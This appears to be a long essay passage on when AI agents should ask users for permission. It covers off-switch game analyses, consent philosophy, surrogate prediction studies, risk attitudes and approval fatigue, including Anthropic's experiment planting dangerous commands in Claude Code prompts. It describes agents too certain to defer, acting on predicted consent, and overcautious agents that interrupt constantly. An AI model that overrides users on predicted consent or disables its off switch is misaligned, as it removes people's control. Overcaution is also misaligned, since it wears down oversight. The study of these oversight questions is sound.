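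The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's goal is clear and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong. An agent could wrongly treat an adult user the same way. Later work points to the same risk. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

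Developers can't solve this by making an agent doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but, past a certain point, less useful. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They also point out that a robot could know a person's preferences perfectly and still lack a fact that the person has. An agent might know that its user hates paying for two broadband contracts but not that a flatmate is staying in the old flat. The estimate of *p* has to allow for ignorance of both preferences and facts.

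### What a question costs

The basic rule treats *c* as fixed, but the burden of a question depends on how the agent words it and what else the user is doing. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave every question a base burden of one unit, then added up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. A bad question could therefore count three times as much as a good one. Another AI model scored the questions. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and when they judged that one took more effort, the measure agreed with them 75% of the time.

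In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) divided the burden of asking into the interruption when a question arrives, the time the user needs to answer it, and the delay to the task. The delay is smaller if the agent has other work to do while it waits, so asking early can help. An agent arranging a house move could ask for a decision about broadband in the morning and compare removal firms until the user answers. It could also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one.

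When several agents share one user, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues proved that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced losses by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes that the user's answers are always correct, so it doesn't cover careless approval. Still, it shows that an otherwise worthwhile question may not be worth asking when a more urgent one is waiting.

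### Does the calculation help real models?

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do a more general version of the calculation. The model estimates how likely each possible user preference is and works out the expected value of its best action. For each question it could ask, it then considers the possible answers and calculates how much hearing one would improve its action on average. It asks the question with the largest benefit after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's benefit exceeds its penalty.

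In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Confidence thresholds could do about as well, but only if someone chose the right one for each task and each penalty for asking a question. In one comparison, the best threshold was 90% when the penalty was low and 50% when it was ten times as high.

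The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a test that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero, so the method must have asked questions that gained less than the penalty. The researchers also gave the method the stakes, one point for a correct animal and ten for a correct diagnosis, whereas an agent arranging a house move isn't told how much a wrong decision would matter.

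Zhang and colleagues adapted the method for customer service and found that it didn't reduce the demand on users' attention. Across eight models and four types of task, that demand was 30.7 on a 100-point scale with the adapted method and 29.5 when models could ask freely, while task performance fell slightly. Their version measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much harm it would prevent, so this isn't a full test of the basic rule. A simple limit of one to three questions cut the demand on attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. But the limit didn't count confirmations that the customer-service rules required, so the finding mostly concerns optional questions and doesn't show that agents can safely skip requests for permission.

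### Simple thresholds

Engineering guides generally recommend simpler rules. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) says an agent should escalate if its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar triggers but includes sensitive data instead of a spending limit. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds contradictory inputs and situations outside the agent's approved scope. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends automatic human review for large transactions and clinical recommendations.

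These rules check each feature separately, while the basic rule multiplies the chance of a mistake by its size. Suppose an agent has a 90% confidence threshold and a $500 spending limit, and is 91% sure that the user wants to pay $450 for a month's storage. The user could cancel but probably wouldn't notice in time, so the expected loss is about $40, yet none of Roitman's triggers applies. An email thanking the removal firm would trigger a question because it is irreversible, though almost nothing is at stake. Roitman's chance of success also differs from *p*, because an agent can be sure of completing a cancellation that the user never wanted.

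A large advantage of simple triggers is that they don't rely on the agent's estimate of the loss. If a developer has marked contract cancellations as irreversible, the agent will ask about the broadband even if it thinks only $20 is at stake or is wrongly 99.9% sure. When the stakes are high, nobody can check whether the agent's confidence is accurate enough, so it makes sense for developers to require a question however confident the agent is. The basic rule is more useful for the many smaller decisions that no trigger covers. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says that where to set them is an open question.

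### If the agent is certain, does it still need permission?

In both the basic rule and the off-switch game, an agent has no reason to ask if it is certain the user would agree. Whether that is right depends on why permission matters.

On one view, the only reason to ask people is to produce good outcomes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists protection among the main arguments for requiring consent in medicine. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor has defended wellbeing as a more plausible basis for informed consent than autonomy. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, he argues that neither ignorance nor false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy, so respect for autonomy can't explain why doctors must tell patients about risks. On this view, if an agent really knew that its user would accept a deduction from the deposit, asking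 would waste the user's time.

The opposing view is that predicted consent isn't consent. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), separates two concerns about autonomy. Nonalienation means your life fits your values, and sovereignty means you have the final say. Predicted consent can help with nonalienation. If a patient is unconscious, a treatment she would have chosen fits her values better than one she would have refused, but she doesn't have the final say in either case. Similarly, if someone filled in your ballot as you would have, the result would be the same, but you wouldn't have voted.

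People can also value a choice for reasons other than getting a better result. T. M. Scanlon's lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1986) are the original source for much of this discussion. Someone may want to choose a leaving present for a neighbour because the gift should express their own feelings, even if an agent would have picked the same one. Being denied a choice can also suggest that other people think you aren't competent to make it. *The concise argument*, a journal editorial, describes Tom Walker's version of this point: being offered the choice matters whether or not you take it up. On this view, a user who replies "you decide" still benefits from having been asked.

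Those who care only about outcomes can answer that real agents are never certain. The ballot example feels wrong partly because we don't trust anyone to predict our votes, and an agent that never asks when it feels certain will seldom find out that it was mistaken. A strict rule requiring permission for some actions may therefore produce the best results overall. This is a good argument for asking in most important cases, but the reason it gives would gradually disappear as agents became more accurate, while the reason based on Enoch's account of sovereignty would remain.

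The law sometimes accepts predicted consent. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), on consent in human-robot interaction, explains that someone may rely on "presumed consent" if they reasonably believe the other person would agree if asked. This typically happens in emergencies, such as pushing a child out of the way of a car. It can also cover minor, customary contact, like tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Whoever makes the contact has to justify it. By analogy, an agent could rely on predicted consent to choose the morning slot, but hardly to accept the landlord's deduction.

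According to *Proactive Service Agents*, feedback from the user can change what a software agent believes the user wants, but it "does not update actual permission". Agency law similarly lets a human agent use such beliefs to interpret an instruction, but not to replace it.

The two views lead to different decisions about the $15 deduction for a missing key. If the agent is 99% sure that the user would accept it, asking prevents an average loss of only 15 cents, so under the basic rule it should accept. The other view adds a term *V* for the wrong done by acting without permission, even if the user would have agreed, so the agent should ask when *r*(1 − *p*)*L* + *V* > *c*. *V* is zero for someone who cares only about outcomes, and large enough to outweigh any ordinary interruption for someone who thinks the user must have the final say. In practice the agent can often avoid choosing between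 the views by adding the deduction to an evening message that the user will read anyway. If that reduces the cost of asking to five cents, the agent should ask even when *V* is zero.

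## Should importance be judged by this user or by a reasonable person?

An agent should escalate anything that could change what the user would choose. "The user" could mean this particular person or a reasonable person in the same position. The distinction usually makes no difference, since almost everybody would want to hear about a $200 exit fee. But suppose the cheapest removal firm sponsors greyhound racing, and the user has adopted two retired racing dogs and would never knowingly pay such a firm. Most people booking a van wouldn't care. Under the reasonable-person standard, the agent can book the firm without mentioning the sponsorship, but under the individual standard it should tell the user first.

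### The case for the individual standard

Consent gives people control over their own affairs, and that control would be worth little if it covered only the choices that others find sensible. The Oklahoma judges relied on this idea when they allowed patients to sue over risks that wouldn't have deterred most people. The philosopher Tom Dougherty defends it more fully in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He writes mainly about people who lie about themselves to persuade someone to have sex, but he also applies the argument to property. In one example, Aisha asks to leave her dog in your flat. She knows you loathe Chihuahuas, so she tells you it is a Great Dane, and you agree. Dougherty argues that you didn't consent to this dog, and that Aisha has in effect trespassed.

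The breed is a deal-breaker, which Dougherty defines as a feature that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. A merely unwelcome feature doesn't count, so if you would have grumbled about a Chihuahua but still let it in, your consent is still valid.

Dougherty lets the person giving consent judge which features are important, because "we must respect other people's wills as they actually are". Any general list of important features, he argues, depends on somebody's view of which reasons are good ones. This is his answer to the objection that only mistakes about important features undermine consent, and that a dog's breed isn't important enough. He also argues that people give up only the rights they intend to give up, and that their intentions have limits they never put into words. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies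 never crossed her mind. Similarly, the greyhound owner who typed "sort out my house move" didn't mean to allow a payment to a firm that supports racing.

Other philosophers think this goes too far. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that Dougherty's argument extends to every deception about a deal-breaker, which he finds troubling because deception does so much to smooth social life. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, explain the wrong differently, arguing that the consent is valid but doesn't cover the act that took place, and that conventions about meaning help to settle which acts it covers. By convention, "book a removal firm" probably covers a firm that sponsors greyhound racing. If so, other people's expectations partly determine what a user has agreed to.

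Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts the awkward consequence of his view that Courtney didn't validly consent, but he concludes that Candace has a full excuse because she had no reason to know. So whether a user really agreed depends on the user's own will, while whether the agent made a mistake depends on what it could have known. A rule for agents has to concern what the agent could have known, because no agent can follow a rule that depends on facts it cannot discover.

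### The case for the reasonable-person standard

The reasonable-person standard is more predictable. A developer can write test cases for it before releasing an agent, and users can learn roughly what the agent will raise with them. Under the individual standard, the right answer to the same test case would vary from user to user.

The reasonable-person test also requires less intimate information. To find the few users who object to greyhound racing, an agent would have to look into every user's private life. Facts about the user's position still count, as John Reibl's approaching pension did, but facts of that kind, such as a bank balance, are much easier to establish than the user's values.

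Under the reasonable-person standard, a court or the developer can review a user's complaint by looking at the agent's records and asking whether a reasonable person would have wanted to know. Under the individual standard, they would have to rely on what the user believes in hindsight, which worried the *Canterbury* judges. After movers drop a piano, its owner may sincerely believe that they would have wanted the agent to ask about insurance, even if they would have dismissed the question a week earlier. If developers were held responsible whenever a user believed this, they would probably make their agents ask about everything.

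One weakness of the reasonable-person standard is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and people who label decisions for tests of agents often disagree. Used alone, the standard would also let an agent ignore a concern the user had plainly stated.

### How well do people guess what matters to someone else?

The individual standard is of little use if nobody can tell what a particular person cares about. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that living as long as possible was a top priority for 96% of patients considering chemotherapy, but it was for only 59%. These doctors were wrong about patients in general, so they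 would have misapplied the reasonable-person standard too. A developer who guesses what reasonable users want without asking any could make the same mistake.

Mulley and colleagues call such errors silent because nobody notices them. They describe Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, who accepts a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. The operation goes well. Then she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused trouble. Susan bitterly regrets the surgery but tries to move on, and her doctor never finds out. Similarly, a user may not complain when an agent picks a removal firm they would have rejected.

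Even people close to a patient often mispredict which treatments the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies by the same team. Patients stated which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma, and their surrogates (the people who would decide for them) tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

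A crude general rule that used no information about the individual did as well as surrogates who knew the patient well. The rule was that patients would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that they would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were hypothetical, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that they were easier than average.

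High overall accuracy can hide failures with people who have unusual preferences. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, mostly because nearly everyone wanted the drug. They identified only one of the five patients who didn't. The individual standard is meant to protect people like those five.

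Later research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median accuracy of 71% in studies that involved cognitive impairment. Two of the older studies it lists found that surrogates predicted more accurately after hearing about a patient's wishes or values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, the discussions make surrogates more willing to guess without making their guesses more accurate.

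### Can software predict individual choices?

Decisions about dying differ from decisions about removal vans, and software can learn from a user's past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well such learning works. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could pass certain data to a tool, such as a banking or travel app. The questions covered eight areas of life, and a quarter included data the task didn't need. Participants could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once, or never share. The two "this once" answers told the assistant to ask again next time.

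People disagreed more about sharing some types of data than others. Nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, but they split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and only 22.2% of financial ones. Individual participants were also less consistent about sensitive subjects. About 85% either allowed or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home requests, while fewer than half did so in shopping, finance or travel.

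Wu and colleagues then had a language model predict each person's answers from their earlier answers, details such as age, education and attitude to privacy, and predictions drawn from similar participants. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident.

In the test, 69.3% of the answers were permissions, so a program that always answered yes would have matched that accuracy. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%, though it correctly predicted most of the refusals, all of which the constant-yes program would have missed. Adding the person's answers to between one and four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even a short personal history is therefore useful, whereas age, education and general attitudes did little on their own.

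The test was easier than real use because it included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out the more than half of answers that told the assistant to ask again, which are the cases where people most clearly wanted to keep the decision. The model was also weakest where people disagreed most. It was right every time about hobbies and interests but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. With payment details, it usually predicted a refusal when the person would have agreed, which does little harm if the agent then asks. It is worse to predict agreement when the person would have refused, and across all the data the model would have done this for about 15% of refusals.

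As with the surrogates, prediction worked best where a general rule would have done nearly as well. This is a reason for an agent to start from the general rule and add what its user has made known.

### What should an agent know about its user?

Australian and British courts apply a combined test to doctors. For an agent, it would cover what a reasonable person in the user's position would want to know, plus anything else the agent knows or should know matters to this user. The second part protects the greyhound owner if the agent had some way to learn about the concern.

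"Should know" is harder to apply to an agent than to a doctor. A doctor has a short consultation and some notes, while an agent may have access to ten years of email. If the agent should know everything it could find, the combined test becomes the individual standard, and the agent has to read private letters even to book a van. If it should know only what is in the current request, it can ignore a clear instruction from last month.

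Dougherty's later paper, *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, suggests that the duty to disclose covers only what someone can reasonably be expected to know. It compares two researchers, one in 1900 and one in 2000, who each give a patient a radium enema without mentioning the danger of radioactivity. Only the researcher in 2000 breaches the duty, because nobody had discovered the danger in 1900. Dougherty adds that burdens, including loss of privacy, may limit the duty further.

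On this basis, an agent should know what the user has told it and what it has read while doing the job. If the user wrote in March, "Never pay anyone connected with greyhound racing", the agent should remember that. The same is probably true if it saw the remark in an email it opened to find the new address. But if the only clue is a few photographs of dogs among thousands of pictures, the agent has no duty to find them and infer the objection. The agent must also have had some way to discover the sponsorship. It should notice a logo on the firm's booking page, but it doesn't have to find a line in an old annual report.

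The agent should search harder when more is at stake. Before it advises on a $1,500 deposit, it should search the mailbox for the landlord's name, as any competent assistant would. Choosing a morning slot doesn't justify a similar search.

An agent that remembers more about a user doesn't necessarily understand them better. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) found that even a person's life story was a poor guide to their end-of-life wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. An agent should therefore give more weight to a user's own words than to a profile inferred from them.

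The agent should also need less evidence about the user to add a question than to drop one. If it suspects from a faint hint that the user cares about greyhounds, it can add one line about the sponsorship to a message it was sending anyway. If the hint is wrong, the user only reads a needless line, whereas if the agent wrongly infers that the user doesn't care about something, the user loses the chance to decide and may never find out. The agent should therefore drop a question that a reasonable person would want only on the basis of something the user has said.

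### Whose attitude to risk should the agent adopt?

Two people can want the same things, agree about the odds and still choose differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) suggests that some surrogate errors reflect different attitudes to risk rather than a misunderstanding of the patient's wishes. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of two diners who both much prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no bookings and has a 50% chance of a free table. One tries it, while the other books somewhere mediocre to be safe.

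The basic rule for when to ask doesn't allow for this, because it compares average losses. Suppose the removal firm offers insurance on the piano for $30, and there is a 1% chance of $2,000 in damage. The average loss is $20, so an agent that goes by averages would decline the insurance, but many users would buy it. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions, so such an agent would take more risks than most of the people it works for.

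Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits, perhaps with a few versions to choose from, like a pension provider's conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. They think copying the user is most plausible when the agent acts as a representative. An agent that writes to landlords and signs contracts in the user's name is a representative, so it should follow the user's attitude to risk when it knows what that is. Developers can still rule out extremes, such as putting all of someone's savings into lottery tickets.

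When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak would have the agent assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them without seat belts, but not to make them late by having the belts repaired, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

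Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution also harms people. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client may cost the client large gains, and they see no reason why missing a gain should matter much less than suffering a loss. In a house move, buying insurance and refundable bookings for everything might cost the user $300 they would happily have saved. Asking is usually the cautious option, so an agent that always followed Buchak's principle would interrupt constantly. The principle is more persuasive for losses that would be hard to recover from, such as a ruined piano or a forfeited deposit, than for a $15 cancellation charge.

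Finding out a user's real attitude is difficult. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict what people actually do, and suggest starting by placing users in a few broad risk classes. The same doubt applies to Wu and colleagues' study, because its participants were sharing imaginary data with an imaginary assistant.

### What personalisation costs

The more an agent learns about its user, the more damage it can do if the information leaks or if the agent serves someone else's interests. A removal firm, for example, would benefit from knowing how much a customer will pay to avoid an argument. The combined test limits this risk when it relies on stated concerns, because an agent can record "no greyhound racing" in one line without building a psychological profile of the user.

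An agent that learns from a user's past choices also learns their mistakes. If a user has paid every exit fee without noticing, the agent may infer that they don't mind exit fees. When participants in the data-permission study wrongly believed that a task needed some item of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would correctly predict that they would share it again, even though they might have refused if they had known the task didn't need it. Mulley and colleagues describe a similar effect in medicine. In a Toronto trial, 58% of patients with stable angina preferred surgery after using an aid that explained the options, compared with 75% of those who hadn't used it.

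Preferences also change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their participants spent only about 18 minutes on the study, so they couldn't measure how quickly a learned preference goes out of date. Suppose a user always chose the cheapest movers as a student, but now has a salary and a piano to move. If the agent keeps booking the cheapest firm without asking, it gets no evidence that the user would now choose differently, and each booking without a complaint seems to confirm the old preference.

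A house move is a particularly bad time to rely on a user's old habits, since people often move because of a new job, a baby or a divorce. An agent can reduce the risk of acting on outdated preferences by storing each one with its date and the user's own words, letting the user correct it, and checking it again when circumstances change. The check can be a question that takes a few seconds to answer, such as "You chose the cheapest firm in 2021. Is price still what matters most?"

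## What happens when people are asked too often?

An agent arranging a house move could ask its user forty questions in a week, such as "Is price still what matters most?" Each takes only a few seconds to answer, but by the fortieth the user may be tapping "yes" without reading. Consent fatigue is this decline in attention when people have to agree to things too often. Developers of AI agents usually call it approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity named it as a core weakness of asking users to confirm each action.

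### Why people stop reading

People pay less attention to anything that keeps coming back without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a review that found the decline began at two or three exposures. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

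Attention also falls when real problems are rare. In laboratory experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A well-behaved agent creates the second situation, because almost every prompt its user checks is harmless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) recall Lisanne Bainbridge's related point from 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures.

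People use agents so that they can do something else, and a prompt interrupts them. Pressing "Allow" is the quickest way to get back to what they were doing. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

Even a user who reads the prompt may learn little from it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, with less information than any other kind of approval request. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The threat they missed most often, which 64.7% of players approved, looked like a routine command to analyse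 a project, but the log just above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside server.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks more can be less safe, because the user's attention runs out. Suppose the user would object to ten of an agent's next 200 actions. If the agent asks about only the 20 riskiest, those might include eight of the ten, and a user who reads all 20 questions properly might refuse six. If the agent asks about all 200, the user is shown all ten but might click through the prompts and refuse only one. These numbers are invented, but they show why *r*, the share of unwanted actions that the user catches, can't stay fixed in the basic rule for when to ask.

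### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In a study of Claude Code published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

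The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table compares the two, with cases of agreement calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

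So people added very little to the check. Used together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked about the same share however long the session lasted.

Consent fatigue would produce a decline like this, but it explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts in their own work. Others may have reasonably decided that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Fast clickers may also account for some of the decline. If they got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among testers who saw the dangerous prompt late, and Anthropic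 doesn't say how it chose when that prompt would appear.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so the experiment probably makes people look more careless than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This comparison avoids the experiment's problem, but it is weaker in other ways because users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods and an AI model graded the harm.

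The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits an automated check. Software can recognise an attempt to wipe a disk without knowing anything about the user, but it would need to know the user to judge whether they would give up $180 of a deposit to avoid an argument with the landlord. The experiment is good evidence that people miss obvious hazards in a stream of routine prompts, but not that software is better than people at deciding what they want.

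Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts users less. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that the automated check was better than constant approvals, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

### When people do better

People can be much better reviewers than the testers were. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip and some purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time.

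| Study | Who reviewed the actions | How common problems were | Share of problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers who didn't know what was being measured | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Non-developers supervising a simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a game about spotting threats | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

The two groups who did better encountered problems often and knew that their job was to judge the agent's actions. That fits the laboratory evidence on rare targets, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. For example, Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers and the game's players had to interpret commands. Some of the actions that exceeded the request in Yan's study may also have been welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants who reviewed everything let the agent call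 the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

Users who are too suspicious of prompts also block safe commands, which can keep the agent from getting work done. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command, which cleared out old build files, 45% of the time.

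Showing people fewer prompts may not restore their attention. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants refused 53.9% of those seven, which was no better than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and the result might be different after a month.

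### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate by itself doesn't show whether users are reading the prompts. If five prompts in a thousand should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the thousand, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. A developer could hardly tell these users apart from their rates alone. To find out whether a user is paying attention or is right by luck, the developer needs a test with a known right answer, such as a planted command that the user should refuse.

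Users may also be supervising in ways that approval rates don't capture. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more freedom. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues note that, in the same usage data, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than answering prompts. This only helps if they step in before the agent does something they can't undo.

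Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, probably because people engage with questions they can answer. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A request to approve a command covers one technical step whose purpose may be unclear. In the house move, a user who gets the keys on the 16th can correct the plan "I'll book the van for the 14th and end the broadband the same day", but couldn't spot the mistake from the prompt "Allow access to the broadband provider's website?"

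There are other explanations. Plans may contain more mistakes than commands do, and users may reject a plan simply to ask for a small revision. So the 39% and 97% figures don't prove that users read plans carefully or that they ignore permission prompts. Still, the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues also suggests that people care most about the direction of the work. Developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

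All this favours asking about a plan, or a decision the user would recognise, rather than each technical step. But approval of a plan can't cover what the agent finds out later. For example, a user who approved "settle the deposit" on Monday did so before hearing about the landlord's email promising a new carpet.

### What users say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast, which left 203 respondents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

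People who carefully reviewed an agent's output were not noticeably more careful about approving its actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, a user might proofread a letter an agent wrote, then approve sending it without checking the address.

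Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey can't show why, and the controls may not fully account for heavy users both approving more and hearing about more problems. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning users about fatigue will cure it.

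These are people's accounts of their own habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without study can be reasonable. The researchers also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that people look less closely as requests mount up within a session. Anthropic's experiment is some evidence for this, with the doubts already mentioned.

In other surveys, the share of users who say they read prompts carefully varies a lot. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 47.7% said they did, and another 20.6% said they approved by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

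Prompts added as a precaution can lead users to turn off prompts altogether, which may be the most harmful result of asking too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, a user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

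### How older warnings changed

Browser makers, regulators and hospitals faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Google later redesigned the warning so that the safe choice was a prominent button and continuing to the site took an extra click. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that nearly 30% more users then stayed safe, although the new warning didn't get people to understand the danger.

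Early versions of Android showed users a list of the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and they had to accept all of them or go without the app. In a 2012 study, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Since 2015, Android has asked about sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, and users can refuse one without losing the app.

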